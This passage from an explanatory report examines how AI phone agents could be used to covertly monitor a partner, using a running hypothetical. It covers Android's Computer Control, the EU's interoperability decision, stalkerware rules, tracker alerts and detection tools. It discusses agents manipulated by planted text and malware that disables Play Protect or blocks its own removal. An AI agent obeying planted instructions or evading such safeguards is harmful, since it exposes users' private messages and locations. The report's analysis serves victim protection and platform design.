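Industry contacts told Sacks that Chinese regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene. Under official guidelines, an agent should now get permission from the app as well as the user. ByteDance has not abandoned the idea. When a Yicai journalist tested the successor model in September 2026, the agent left the payment step to the user. This helps protect the user's money, which addresses part of the banks' complaint, but it does not protect the user's messages.

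### How Computer Control works

Computer Control gives an assistant narrower access than Doubao had. If a preloaded assistant booked Nadia's dinner with Tom, the process that Google describes to developers would go like this:

1. The assistant requests a session for the messaging app and the booking app. Android allows only one session at a time.
2. Android shows a dialog that asks whether the assistant may automate these apps. The dialog comes from the system, so the assistant cannot leave it out.
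3. If Nadia agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display, much as it does when a phone casts to a television.
4. The assistant opens the apps one after the other, takes screenshots, and sends taps, swipes and text.
5. When a step needs Nadia's own decision, such as confirming the booking, the assistant hands control to her. She can also take over herself.

The assistant would still see Nadia's other chats in the list, as in the earlier example, but it could not look into apps outside the session.

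### What would the phone's owner see?

The permission dialog, whose wording 9to5Google found in Android's code, warns that the assistant will be able to see and operate other apps "even when the apps are in the background". The code also contains a warning for anyone who opens an app while an assistant is operating it, with a button to stop the task and open the app. Nadia might therefore discover Daniel's hidden task just by opening her messages while the assistant is operating that app.

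Gemini also lets users watch it work, and they can take over or stop the task at any time from the chat or the notification. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* says that Gemini starts a task only when a user tells it to.

These controls work well if Nadia is holding the phone while someone else's task is running, but they do little if Daniel picks up the phone, gives Gemini a task and waits for the answer, because he then sees the notification. Google says Gemini has safeguards against harmful requests, but a question about Nadia's last few rides looks the same whether she or Daniel asks it.

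Daniel would have to keep coming back to Nadia's phone, though. Google offers screen automation only in the Gemini app on Android, so he could not operate the apps on her phone by signing in to her account on a laptop. Google also limits how many screen automation requests a user can make each day.

Nadia can set the permission for screen automation to "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". Anyone else who has the unlocked phone can change this setting. Refusing the permission blocks only screen automation. Gemini uses what Google calls Connected Apps instead of screen automation where it can, and these have separate settings and remain available when screen automation is off.

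### Which phones have it?

Google's help page lists the feature as available on three Pixel 10 models and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series. It is in beta and works in English for adults in the United States and South Korea, except on Pixel phones in South Korea. The page doesn't list any EU country as supported.

Google's examples of tasks for Gemini's screen automation are booking rides and ordering food and groceries. Ride and order histories can reveal where a person lives and has been, but they reveal less than their messages would. Google excludes work, school and supervised accounts, so an employer or parent who manages one can't use the feature through it.

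Google's developer guide allows for assistants other than its own to use Computer Control if a phone maker preloads them. The European Commission describes Computer Control as reserved for Google's own services, such as Gemini. Both can be true if no other preloaded assistant has the permission yet.

Apple offers other companies' assistants nothing comparable on the iPhone. It has instead proposed to the Commission that an outside assistant pass its requests to the operating system's own agent. According to Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a critical commentary on the EU's decision for Android, Apple has not published technical details of that proposal.

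### The EU's order to open Android

The Digital Markets Act requires very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give competitors the same access to an operating system's features as the gatekeepers' own services have. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI assistants on Android, and on 16 July it adopted a binding decision.

The Commission's reason was competition. About 60 per cent of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, and Gemini can do things on those phones that a rival such as ChatGPT cannot. Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank in Brussels, argued for such rules while the measures were still a draft, because ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

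The decision covers 11 features. Four concern ways to activate an assistant and the use of AI models on the phone. The other seven, listed in the table, affect what an assistant could learn about the phone's user or do in her name.

| Feature | What rival assistants will get | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen automation | Operating apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
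| Structured integration | Functions that apps offer to assistants, including Gmail, Google Messages and Phone | Yes |
| Central access to app data | Data that apps keep on the phone and have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Screen contents, location and other signals, so that the assistant can make suggestions without being asked | Yes |
| System integration | Settings such as Bluetooth and do-not-disturb mode | Yes |
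| Ambient data | Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Background execution | Running while nobody is looking at the assistant or using the phone | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It must do so in Android 18, by 1 August 2027, but it has until August 2028 to provide one voice feature, which lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

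The user has to consent before an assistant can access a feature. For ambient data, rivals must meet the same conditions on consent and awareness as Google.

Some of the Commission's examples show why this matters for covert monitoring. An assistant could suggest a reply in a chat or answer a question about a place the user recently visited. These features are useful to Nadia, but they require access to information that her partner might want.

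### Who can get certified?

Google may restrict the five features marked "Yes" to assistants that meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity. It must publish draft terms for this scheme by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May 2027, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Independent bodies, as well as Google, will be able to certify assistants.

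Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes the criteria in the published measures. They deal with three things:

- **The assistant's abilities.** It must be able to reason well enough to interpret what a user wants and act on it autonomously.
- **Its resistance to attack.** It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would presumably include prompt injection.
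- **Its developer.** The company must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for checking how well its assistant withstands them.

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. It also approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals.

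The draft of April 2026 had no such scheme. Wolters Kluwer considers the change a step backwards, because the criteria are too vague to test and Google will apply them to its own competitors. In a 2025 decision about Apple, the Commission had refused to let a gatekeeper decide which companies to trust. That case concerned physical devices that connect to an iPhone. The Commission most likely made the change because it now regards AI agents as riskier.

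The public will also see less of how Google carries out the decision than it would have under the draft, which would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. The final measures require a public version only of the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

### Google's and Apple's objections

Three weeks after the decision, Google security managers Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) welcomed certification in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* but argued that the measures leave several ways around it.

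For covert monitoring, their most serious complaint is about ambient data. They say that because certification doesn't apply to it, Google would have to give any app "continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens". The point about certification fits the Commission's list, which doesn't mark ambient data as a restricted feature. The claim that access would be hidden is less convincing, because rivals get access under the same conditions of user awareness as Google's services, and Android already shows an indicator when an app uses the microphone or camera. If Google's own assistant had to display a clear sign while it read the screen, rivals would have to as well.

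Kleidermacher and Liderman also say that users must be able to bypass certification and give screen automation to any app. They fear that scammers would talk people into doing so. The Commission's published explanation of the decision does not mention a bypass, so its exact form is unclear. If the bypass works as Google describes, it would help Daniel more than it would help a scammer, because Daniel doesn't have to persuade anyone.

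A third complaint is that outside bodies could certify an assistant without any oversight by Google. This seems overstated, because Google approves those bodies and can revoke a certificate. But Google wants to make the final decision on every assistant itself.

Google has an interest in keeping its competitors out, so its warnings need outside support. Twelve security specialists signed the statement, though some work for companies that test or certify products, such as DEKRA and TrustCB, which might gain business from a strict scheme. This interest doesn't make them wrong, and DEKRA points out a real tension between one EU law that opens up powerful functions and another, the Cyber Resilience Act, that requires manufacturers to minimize a device's exposure.

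Apple (2026) responded to the draft in May. The measures don't bind Apple, but it expects that the Commission may try to apply similar ones to the iPhone. It mainly criticizes the draft for relying on consent screens. Apple argues that people can't understand how the permanent, system-wide permissions of several assistants interact, and so can't give informed consent to them.

Apple also complained that Google would be unable to exclude a company it knew was abusing its access. The final decision partly addresses this by allowing Google to suspend an assistant, but the suspension rule covers only the restricted features. Daring Fireball writes that Google is not allowed to apply any checks to rival assistants, but this overlooks the certification scheme.

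Apple's alternative is an agent inside the operating system that carries out requests for other companies' assistants. Nadia's assistant would ask it to book the table, and Apple's agent would read the chat and operate the booking app. The outside company could then receive the result without the screenshots. This would protect Tom's messages from one more company, but every rival would depend on how well Apple's agent worked. It would also make no difference to Daniel, who wants only the answer.

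The European Commission answers all these objections with four safeguards: the user's consent, certification, the gatekeeper's right to take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect its system, and existing EU law on privacy and security. In its press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the Commission calls these safeguards robust, but that is hard to judge before the certification terms exist. The Commission also leaves Google to work out how far it can restrict ambient data without breaking the decision.

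Apple and the Commission disagree about whether people can understand what they agree to, but Daniel would understand the consent screen perfectly well.

### The court challenge

On 28 September 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision. Digital Policy Alert lists the action as Case T-639/26. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also argues that Android is already open to other companies' services.

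Challenging an EU decision in court does not in itself suspend it, so the 2027 deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise. The July proceedings could not lead to a fine. The Commission would have to open a separate investigation to punish Google for missing a deadline.

Even if Google loses, rivals may not use the new access. Daring Fireball calls this the most likely outcome, because developers would have to build features for Android users in the EU alone. It cites the precedent of Apple, which had to allow other companies' browser engines on the iPhone in the EU. No company has brought one. But a browser engine is a large piece of software, whereas companies such as OpenAI already have assistants on Android and would only have to connect them to the new functions. Some developers also have a further reason to use the new access, because Google Play no longer allows their agents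 to act through the accessibility service.

### Does certification protect the monitored person?

Certification would help against some watchers. A stalkerware maker's simple recording app would probably fail the test of reasoning ability, and a company with a history of leaking data might fail the developer test. An assistant that resists planted instructions would also be safer for Nadia after she has left Daniel.

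It helps much less while Daniel can still pick up her phone. Suppose he installs a well-known, certified assistant on it and agrees to everything. The company is reputable, the assistant withstands attacks, and someone has given explicit consent. This could meet all the criteria that Wolters Kluwer quotes, because none of them concerns the relationship between the person who consents and the person who uses the phone.

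The new features might make the monitoring harder to notice, since screen automation doesn't move the apps on the visible screen. Context-aware intelligence lets an assistant follow what happens on the phone without waiting for a question. If the assistant were signed in to an account that Daniel controlled, its answers could reach his devices, as bank balances did with Doubao. How much of this would be possible depends on what each company lets its assistant do and on the notices Android shows.

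Google's power to suspend an assistant is a poor remedy when a customer uses one to spy on his partner. The power applies to harmful practices by the assistant itself, and one such customer is not evidence of those. Google would have a better case if a company advertised its assistant to jealous partners. Even then, a suspension would cut off every honest user, which is a reason to make suspensions rare.

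The certification terms could still deal with the problem, since they may include privacy standards. Google could, for example, require an assistant to keep notifying the phone's user after setup. But the decision also forbids unnecessary friction for rivals and entitles them to access as effective as Google's own, so Google would find it hard to require other assistants to show a reminder that Gemini doesn't. Google has to consult third parties on the draft terms, and organisations that support victims of partner abuse could then ask for a rule requiring reminders from both Gemini and its competitors.

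## What consent and visibility should platforms guarantee?

A permission screen informs whoever is holding the phone during setup. If Daniel sets up an agent on Nadia's phone to watch her, she can find out only from something that reaches her once she has the phone back. Two existing systems try to tell people that someone is monitoring them. Google Play requires monitoring apps to stay visible on the monitored person's phone, and Apple and Google warn people about Bluetooth trackers that someone may have hidden in their bag or car. Neither was designed for phone agents, but both have failed in ways that a guarantee for agents would have to avoid.

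### Google Play's rules for monitoring apps

Google Play accepts apps for monitoring another person only if they are for parents to use on their children or companies to use on individual employees. Google treats other apps that send someone's personal data to a third party for monitoring as stalkerware. A permitted app must show a notification the whole time it is running, have an icon that clearly identifies it, and describe the monitoring in its store listing. It must not hide what it does or link to a version outside the store that breaks these rules.

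The developer also has to label the app as a monitoring tool in its files. According to Google's *Use of the isMonitoringTool Flag*, reviewers compare this label with the app's description, and Play Protect then warns the phone's user that a monitoring app is installed. mLite's makers made their own notification inconspicuous by giving it a transparent icon, but a developer can't do that to the Play Protect warning because it comes from Google.

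Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2020) forbids monitoring a spouse even if the spouse agrees. Google seems to have been less strict at first. Privacy International's *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification* (2020) quotes a wording that would have allowed such monitoring as long as the app displayed a notification. The stricter version makes sense, because a spouse may agree out of fear.

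Privacy International, a campaign group, objected from the start that the person who installs the app can also hide its notification. Android 14 made this easier. According to Google's *Behavior changes*, users can now dismiss notifications that apps had made permanent, except while the phone is locked. Software that employers use to manage phones is exempt, so an employee can't dismiss its notice by accident. But anyone holding a child's unlocked phone can swipe away the notice from an ordinary parental control app.

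Google has also enforced the rules poorly, as the late label on mLite and the missing one on Cerberus show. In an experiment, other researchers published their own spyware app on Google Play, and Play Protect missed it for weeks (mentioned in Vijay et al.).

Apps from outside the store can ignore its rules. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compared 20 parental control apps from Google Play with 20 from elsewhere. Seventeen of the 20 from elsewhere told the person installing them to switch off Play Protect, which would otherwise have recognised 13 of the 20. According to St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences' *Child Protection Apps Infringe on Privacy*, the researchers identified eight of these 20 as potential stalkerware.

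Parental monitoring apps are hard to set rules for because they have the same technical functions as stalkerware, and some people use them on partners. Privacy International suggests that Google could require these apps to work through Family Link, its system for managing a child's phone, and employers' apps to work through Android's separate work area. The permission would then depend on how the phone is set up instead of on what the developer says the app is for, and an adult would probably notice if her phone were set up as a child's.

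These rules don't cover a general-purpose phone agent. It sends screen content to its provider to carry out tasks, but nobody markets it for monitoring, so its developer doesn't have to label it or show a permanent notification. Daniel could use it to watch Nadia without the developer breaking any of the rules for monitoring apps. Privacy International's preferred solution would cover this case because Android would base its warnings on what an app can do, and would show either an indicator that nobody can dismiss or regular reminders. It would also cover apps from outside the store.

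### Alerts about unknown trackers

A small tracker such as Apple's AirTag helps people find lost keys or luggage. It sends out Bluetooth signals, and other people's phones pass the tracker's location on to its owner. Someone who hides one in another person's bag can follow that person.

Since May 2024, both iPhones and Android phones have alerted users when an unfamiliar tracking tag keeps moving with them, even if the tag belongs to the other company's system. According to Apple (2024), an iPhone can also display the tag's identifier, make the tag play a sound and explain how to disable it. Google (2024) brought the alerts to every phone with Android 6 or later, including many old ones.

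In *3 ways unknown tracker alerts on Android help keep you safe* (2023), Google said it would hold back its new network for finding lost items until Apple had added its own protections. Google could likewise give agents a new kind of access only once the notices for that access work.

The alerts have been less reliable in practice. In *Will our colleagues detect the AirTag?* (Gerhardt, 2024), 50 people took an AirTag home. All 25 iPhone users got an alert, but only 14 of the 25 Android users did. The system delays alerts to avoid false alarms, so most came after the person had arrived home, when a stalker may already have learned the address.

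In a second experiment, the researchers gave 19 participants a disguised AirTag and told them the study was about activity tracking, so they weren't expecting an alert. According to USENIX, most got a notification within 24 hours. *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection* found that many disregarded it entirely, and that those who responded safely and effectively already knew something about the technology or about this kind of abuse. The researchers recommend clearer, more urgent alerts and step-by-step help with finding and disabling the tag.

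Some tracking tags escape the alerts. *AirCatch* (Mishra, Noubir and colleagues, 2026) describes the protections as uneven across brands and often slow, and warns that a modified tag can defeat systems that rely on its identifier. The paper's detector recognises a tag by small imperfections in its radio signal, which are much harder to change than an identifier. Google's label for monitoring apps has a similar weakness because it depends on developers declaring what their apps do.

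The app from Tile, another tag maker, can scan for unknown tags, but *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) found that the scan misses tags in anti-theft mode. Tile deliberately hides these tags from everyone because a thief who found one would throw it away. An agent that helps recover a stolen phone would raise the same problem. If Google let such an agent work invisibly, Daniel could choose that agent.

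A stalker's tracking tag triggers an alert on the victim's own phone, which the stalker may never have touched. A notice about a phone agent would be less reliable because it would appear on the same phone that Daniel has already unlocked and changed. He could see it first and dismiss it.

### Signal's proposals

The encrypted messaging app Signal can't protect a message from software that reads it off the screen. Two of its representatives proposed remedies at the hacker congress 39C3. Tiwari and Whittaker, in *AI Agent, AI Spy*, make four demands:

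- **Refusal by apps.** A developer should be able to mark an app as sensitive, and agents should then have no access to it by default.
- **Control by users.** People should be able to allow or deny AI access for each app separately.
- **Transparency.** Companies should explain in plain language what data their agents read, how they use it and how they protect it.
- **Independent testing.** Researchers who look for weaknesses in these systems should have legal protection.

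Signal has already used a copy-protection feature to stop screenshot software from capturing its messages. Tiwari and Whittaker call such tricks unsustainable and want an officially supported way to do this. They cite Microsoft's Recall, which kept a visual record of what people did on their computers, as an example of why testing matters. Microsoft redesigned Recall after technically informed protests.

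For Nadia, refusal by apps is the most useful of the four, because a messaging app that shuts out agents does so no matter who set up the agent. But if the phone's user can override that refusal by default, Daniel can override it too. If the user can't, Nadia can no longer have her agent read Tom's suggestion, and app companies get another way to block competitors, as critics suspected WeChat of doing.

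Android would also have to distinguish agents from screen readers, because both may use the accessibility service. An app that shut out every accessibility service would become unusable for blind people. The exemption for accessibility tools could apply here too, but it would have the same weakness, because an agent for people with motor impairments would keep its access no matter who installed it.

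Separate controls for each app and plain-language explanations mainly protect Nadia from the agent's maker. They would do little to protect her from a partner who makes the choices for her.

### China's guidelines for agents

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese authorities published a policy document, *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Phone agents were one reason for it. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named phone assistants first among the new products and said that agents' autonomy and high-level permissions had brought security risks, such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions.

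Point 6 deals with the user's authority. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised them
- decisions that the agent may make autonomously

Users keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority" over the agent's autonomous actions, and the agent must not do more than they have authorised. Other points call for ways to trace an agent's behaviour in important uses and for measures to stop people from using agents to violate privacy.

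The document doesn't say which decisions belong in which group. Booking a table might need authorisation and reading a chat might not, or the reverse. It also refers to "users" without considering that one person may set up an agent on another's phone, so Daniel could claim the right to know and the final decision for himself.

China's policy document on AI agents has weak legal force. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it guidelines. The part on safety mostly tells officials to research, explore or encourage measures, and it sets no fines. Point 6 has firmer wording but doesn't name anyone who must enforce it. The closest thing to a penalty is a plan for voluntary credit ratings of companies, with unspecified disciplinary action for offences such as misusing technology.

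Sensitive sectors would face stricter treatment, with registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the document relies on companies' self-assessment and on rules made by platforms and the industry. It doesn't specify which category covers phone assistants, but one that books restaurants would probably get the lighter treatment. Binding rules may follow, since PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster work on AI legislation.

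### Consent that changes with use

A user may approve an agent to order food and later find that it also reads her messages to suggest replies. According to Sacks, the Chinese data law scholar Wang Yuan argues that a single approval at the start no longer works for such systems, because even the company can't know in advance how an agent will use the information. Wang proposes "dynamic" consent, which users can adjust as the uses change, but warns that too many pop-ups annoy people and stop having any effect.

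Sacks also reports ideas that require fewer decisions from the user. A company could delete data automatically after a set time, which would also leave less for Daniel to find in an old conversation. Chen Tianhao, the Tsinghua professor, suggests that an agent should detect risky steps such as payments, stop, and return control to the user, and thinks this might have to be mandatory. Gemini is already meant to do something similar before it sends a message.

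Both proposals assume that the person asked for consent is the one whose data is affected. Protecting a monitored person would also require consent from whoever normally uses the phone.

### Six guarantees and four kinds of misuse

These precedents and proposals suggest six guarantees platforms could offer. The table rates each one against an agent that Daniel sets up, an account he shares, malware, and an agent that someone manipulates with planted text. The ratings are judgements based on how each kind of misuse works, not on trials.

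| Guarantee | Agent set up by someone else | Shared account | Malicious app | Manipulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limited by app, task and time | Some help: he has to come back to renew it | Little: saved answers stay readable | Some help, if the limit covers the accessibility service | Strong for apps outside the task |
| Renewed consent by the usual user | Strong, if the question reaches her when she is alone | Little, unless a new device also triggers a question | Some help, but a scammer may deceive her again | Little, except before risky actions |
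| Indicator that nobody can hide | Strong while she is looking at the phone | None: he reads on another device | Some help, if Android controls it | Little: she expects the agent to be working |
| Readable activity log | Strong, if he can't edit it | Little, unless it includes other devices | Some help, if Android writes it | Some help, but only afterwards |
| Notice of remote access or account sharing | Strong, unless he uses only her phone | Strong | Little: the app has its own server | Little: no new device signs in |
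| One-step shutdown | Strong, until he sets it up again | Strong, if it signs out other devices | Strong, if the app can't block it | Stops the task, but can't recall what the agent sent |

### Limiting apps, tasks and time

Computer Control already limits an assistant to a few apps in each session. If Android applied a similar limit to the accessibility service, Nadia could give her agent access to only the messaging and booking apps until it had booked the table. Planted text in the booking app then couldn't make the agent open her photos or email. But a limit by app can't restrict the agent to Tom's chat. If Nadia had mentioned her new address in another conversation, a manipulated agent could still find it.

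A limit by task is harder to enforce because Android can detect which app is open, but not why the agent is reading it. The agent reads the same screen whether it is finding a restaurant in Tom's message or reporting the message to Daniel. To distinguish the two tasks, Android would have to rely on the agent's model or on a filter such as CAPED, which works from the instruction it receives.

A time limit on the agent's access protects best against someone who can no longer reach the phone. If access expired after a week, Nadia's former partner would lose it within a week of moving out. A partner who still lived with her could renew it in a minute, although he would risk being caught each time.

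Expiring permissions could lock some disabled people out of their phones. Someone who can't use her hands and operates the phone through an agent may be unable to press the button that renews the agent's access. She needs permission that lasts until she ends it. Android could grant this to the tools she depends on and periodically remind her of it with a prompt she can answer by voice. Android could also make sending results to another device a separate permission, which she probably doesn't need permanently.

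### Asking the person who uses the phone

Android can't distinguish Daniel from Nadia if he enters her passcode. A fingerprint or face scan would be better evidence, but he may have registered his own finger, and some people can't use either and need the passcode.

Choosing when to ask for consent could protect Nadia more than checking who gives it. Daniel controls the phone during setup and perhaps for a few minutes afterwards. If Android asked for confirmation at an unpredictable time over the following days, Nadia would probably be holding the phone. The request would list the agent, the apps it can read and the account that receives its answers. If nobody confirmed, the agent would lose access. This has the main strength of a tracker alert, which also reaches the person being followed after the stalker has gone.

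Android would have to ask this question rarely. If it asked every day, Nadia would tap "Allow" without reading, as Wang fears, and Daniel could rely on that. Android might ask once after setup, and again only when something important changes, such as the agent gaining access to her messages or starting to take instructions from another device. The notice that Google Play requires at setup can't replace this question, because the installer is the one who reads it.

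Asking repeatedly for consent can't protect someone who isn't free to refuse. Daniel could tell Nadia to confirm the agent, or demand to know why it had stopped. Google Play deals with this by banning the monitoring of a spouse, whether or not the spouse consents. That rule works for an app made for monitoring, but Google can't ban couples from using an ordinary assistant.

### An indicator that nobody can hide

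The operating system has to draw the indicator that an agent is running, because developers can disguise an ordinary notification and whoever installs the agent can silence it. Users already can't dismiss the chip that appears while Gemini operates an app. Google could require the same for every agent, including those that rivals will run under the EU decision.

An agent that only reads the screen is harder to make visible. Screen readers and some password managers use the accessibility service all day, so an indicator for every use would always be on for their users and be useless to them. Android could instead show the indicator when a service sends screen content off the phone, but it may not be able to detect what an app is sending. It would be simpler to show the name of any app that can read the screen each time someone opens a messaging or banking app, except for screen-reading apps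 that the phone's usual user has confirmed. Blind users would need a sound or spoken notice instead of a symbol.

Google Play requires monitoring apps to be visible to the people they monitor, including children and employees. The same rule should apply to agents, though parents and employers may object that a visible notice defeats the purpose. A parent of a young child may have good reason to prevent the child from switching off the monitoring, and a company may need to manage a phone that it owns, but neither reason requires secrecy. An employee who knows that an agent reads her work phone can keep her private messages on another one.

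Even a good indicator may go unnoticed, as the disguised AirTags did. It also disappears when the task ends, so Nadia would miss a task that ran while she was asleep.

### A log she can read

A log would show the phone's user in the morning what an agent did overnight. Each entry could give the agent's name, the apps it opened, the time, and whether someone started the task on the phone or from another device. An entry showing that the agent opened the user's messages at 3 a.m. would be enough to make them suspicious. The log would have to go back further than the 24 hours covered by Android's privacy dashboard, which is too short for someone who checks once a month.

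The log shouldn't contain what the agent read or wrote, because the agent's chat history already holds its answers and a second copy would give Daniel another place to look. But even a list of apps can endanger Nadia if she has used her agent to contact a women's shelter through a dedicated app.

If anyone with the passcode can delete entries, Daniel can remove his own, but if nobody can, Nadia can't hide hers from him. Android could let people delete entries but leave a note that something is missing, which would warn Nadia but also make Daniel suspicious if he checked her phone. No setting is safe for both situations, but keeping the entries brief and deleting them automatically after a few weeks would limit the harm.

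The traceability in China's guidelines is meant to prevent serious risks from an agent's improper conduct in important uses. The guidelines don't say that the phone's user should be able to read the records.

### Telling her about other devices

The guarantees on the phone itself would not reveal that Daniel is reading her agent's answers on an old tablet. To reveal this, the service has to tell her when another device opens the agent's history, gives it a task or receives its answers. An alert about a new sign-in isn't enough, because the tablet may have been signed in for years.

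The phone itself should also display the notice, whoever owns the account, and name the account that receives the agent's answers. Companies normally send security alerts to the account's owner. If Daniel signed the agent on Nadia's phone in to his own account, the alert about his own activity would go to him instead of her.

When a user stops sharing, the other person's access must actually end. The Tile study describes how someone who briefly had access to a partner's phone could keep a secret key and use it to follow the partner's tag after the official sharing had stopped. To prevent this, an agent service would have to cancel old sign-ins and keys on its servers as well as remove the other person's device from the list of connected devices.

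This would probably be the cheapest of the six guarantees for companies that already keep such lists, and it would address the form of misuse that needs the least skill. One drawback is that couples who willingly share a tablet would get notices about each other's ordinary use. To limit this, the service could send one notice for each device and repeat it only occasionally.

### Switching everything off safely

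Nadia should be able to stop the surveillance without first finding out which app, permission or account is responsible. One control in Android's settings could end running tasks, withdraw agents' access to the screen, cancel scheduled tasks and sign out other devices. No app should be able to cover this control, as PromptSpy covered the buttons for uninstalling PromptSpy. Someone who depends on an agent to use the phone needs a version that cuts off other people and devices but keeps local assistance running.

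Daniel could switch everything back on the next time he had the phone, so the control would need its own later notice, such as the question asked at an unpredictable time.

The greater danger is that Daniel notices. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) cites research showing that stalkers may escalate when their methods stop working, so removing stalkerware could put a victim at greater risk. Privacy International warns that even a change in how the victim uses the phone could have the same effect. If the agent's daily report stops, Daniel may confront Nadia, or he may link her messaging app to his computer instead, which these guarantees would not reveal.

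Gerhardt and colleagues want alerts to be more urgent, which makes sense for a stranger's tracker, but a loud warning on Nadia's phone while Daniel is sitting beside her could do harm. An indicator that appears whenever an agent is active is safer in one respect, because Daniel can't tell from it whether she has understood what it means. If the phone instead displays a message that it has discovered spying, anyone who sees the message will realize that she now knows.

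Vague alerts aren't safe either. CyberInsider's *Android's default security tool fails to detect most stalkerware apps* describes a 2025 AV-Comparatives test that found security apps often give stalkerware a generic label and may leave victims unsure what they are facing or how to respond safely. A useful notice would plainly list what the agent can read and who receives it. It would appear silently once Nadia has unlocked the phone, and suggest that she get advice on a device Daniel can't reach before she changes anything.

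The shutdown control should likewise show Nadia what Daniel would notice if she used it, and it shouldn't notify him. It could offer a pause that looks like a lost connection, though he wouldn't be fooled if he knew about the feature. Nadia may also decide to leave the agent running for a while and plan her departure on another phone, so Android shouldn't switch it off without asking her.

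## How could covert monitoring through an agent be detected?

Without such guarantees, Nadia would need another way to find out that Daniel was using an agent to watch her. The first sign may be Daniel mentioning a dinner with Tom that she never told him about. Prakash and colleagues, some of whom help survivors at technology clinics, note that an abuser's unusually detailed knowledge of someone's phone activity may point to spyware. The four chatbots in their study all omitted this sign and instead listed static during calls, odd text messages or pop-ups, which the researchers have not found reliable.

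She couldn't tell how Daniel got his information just from what he knows. He could have linked her messaging app to his computer, or heard it from a mutual friend Tom had told. Evidence of an agent might exist on the phone, in the apps the agent operated, or in the records of the company that runs its AI model.

### Checking the phone

Nadia could begin with a permission review, checking the phone's settings for apps that have powerful access and that she doesn't recognise. She would naturally start with the list of accessibility services, but it wouldn't show an assistant that reads the screen by another route, and it might miss a lot of stalkerware. In the dataset behind *Thwart Me If You Can*, only 600 apps, or 7.12 per cent, used accessibility services to capture the screen's contents. Nadia would also have to check which apps can read her notifications, location and files. In the agent's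 own settings, she would need to see which account it uses, which devices are connected and whether anyone has scheduled a task.

Play Protect does part of this work automatically by looking for known malicious code and suspicious behaviour. Xu and colleagues tried to install ten malware samples that abuse the accessibility service on a phone running Android 13. Play Protect blocked eight of them at first, but let all eight through after the researchers made a trivial change to the files. Ten samples are too few to estimate how much malware Play Protect catches, but the test shows that a scanner can detect one copy of a program and miss an almost identical one.

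### How DVa analyses malware

Deleting malware doesn't tell the phone's owner what it may already have done. Xu and colleagues developed DVa to find out which apps a malicious program targets and what it can do in them. DVa works like this:

1. It receives a copy of an app that a scanner such as Play Protect has already identified as malware.
2. It runs the malware on a test phone and makes about 37,000 popular apps appear to be installed there. It also imitates the accessibility events that Android sends when someone opens those apps. This prompts the malware to load its code for the apps it targets.
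3. It traces that code to work out what the malware would do in each app, such as copying a password or transferring money.
4. It opens the settings pages that a user would need to remove the malware, and records whether the malware closes them.

The owner could then get a list of the apps on her own phone that the malware was able to attack.

The researchers tested all 9,850 malware samples on five Pixel 3 phones. DVa took an average of 110 seconds per sample. The malware had an average of 13.9 routines for abusing each app it targeted. Of the 4,291 samples with identifiable targets, 3,022 attacked authenticator apps, which produce the one-time codes that protect many accounts.

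The results also show why a permission review may fail. Ninety-two per cent of the samples could stop the user from withdrawing the accessibility permission, and 89 per cent could disable protections such as Play Protect. These tests used Android 9, but in a smaller test of 14 samples, 28 of the 42 harmful behaviours seen on Android 9 still worked on Android 13.

Xu and colleagues checked DVa against their own manual analysis of 20 malware samples. DVa found 206 of the 220 targeted apps and every method the malware used to stay on the phone. In the main test, however, it found no targets for 5,559 samples. Most of these needed instructions from servers that no longer responded, so the true number of targeted apps may be higher than 215.

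DVa would do little to help Nadia if Daniel used an ordinary agent. It starts only after another scanner has identified an app as malware. It also does not cover programs that record all typing or take regular screenshots without targeting a particular app, and stalkerware works more like those programs. An ordinary agent also has no separate spying code for DVa to find.

### Scanning a phone in a clinic

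Someone who knows a person's situation can look for things that an automatic scanner would miss. In *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*, Havron, Freed and colleagues (2019) describe a consultation service they developed with a New York City office for survivors of domestic violence. The consultant first asks what worries the client, then maps her devices, accounts and family members. A child's tablet, for example, may give an abuser a way into the mother's account.

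The consultant then connects the client's phone to a computer and runs a scanner called ISDi. ISDi lists the installed apps, including those without a visible icon, and highlights the ones known to be risky in abusive relationships. It also checks whether someone has removed the phone's normal security limits. It doesn't read messages or photos.

Because an abuser might be watching the phone during a scan, the researchers tested whether six spyware products would reveal that ISDi was scanning it. Five gave the abuser no sign of the scan. The sixth, Cerberus, could retrieve a log showing that someone had connected the phone by USB, but not that they had scanned it.

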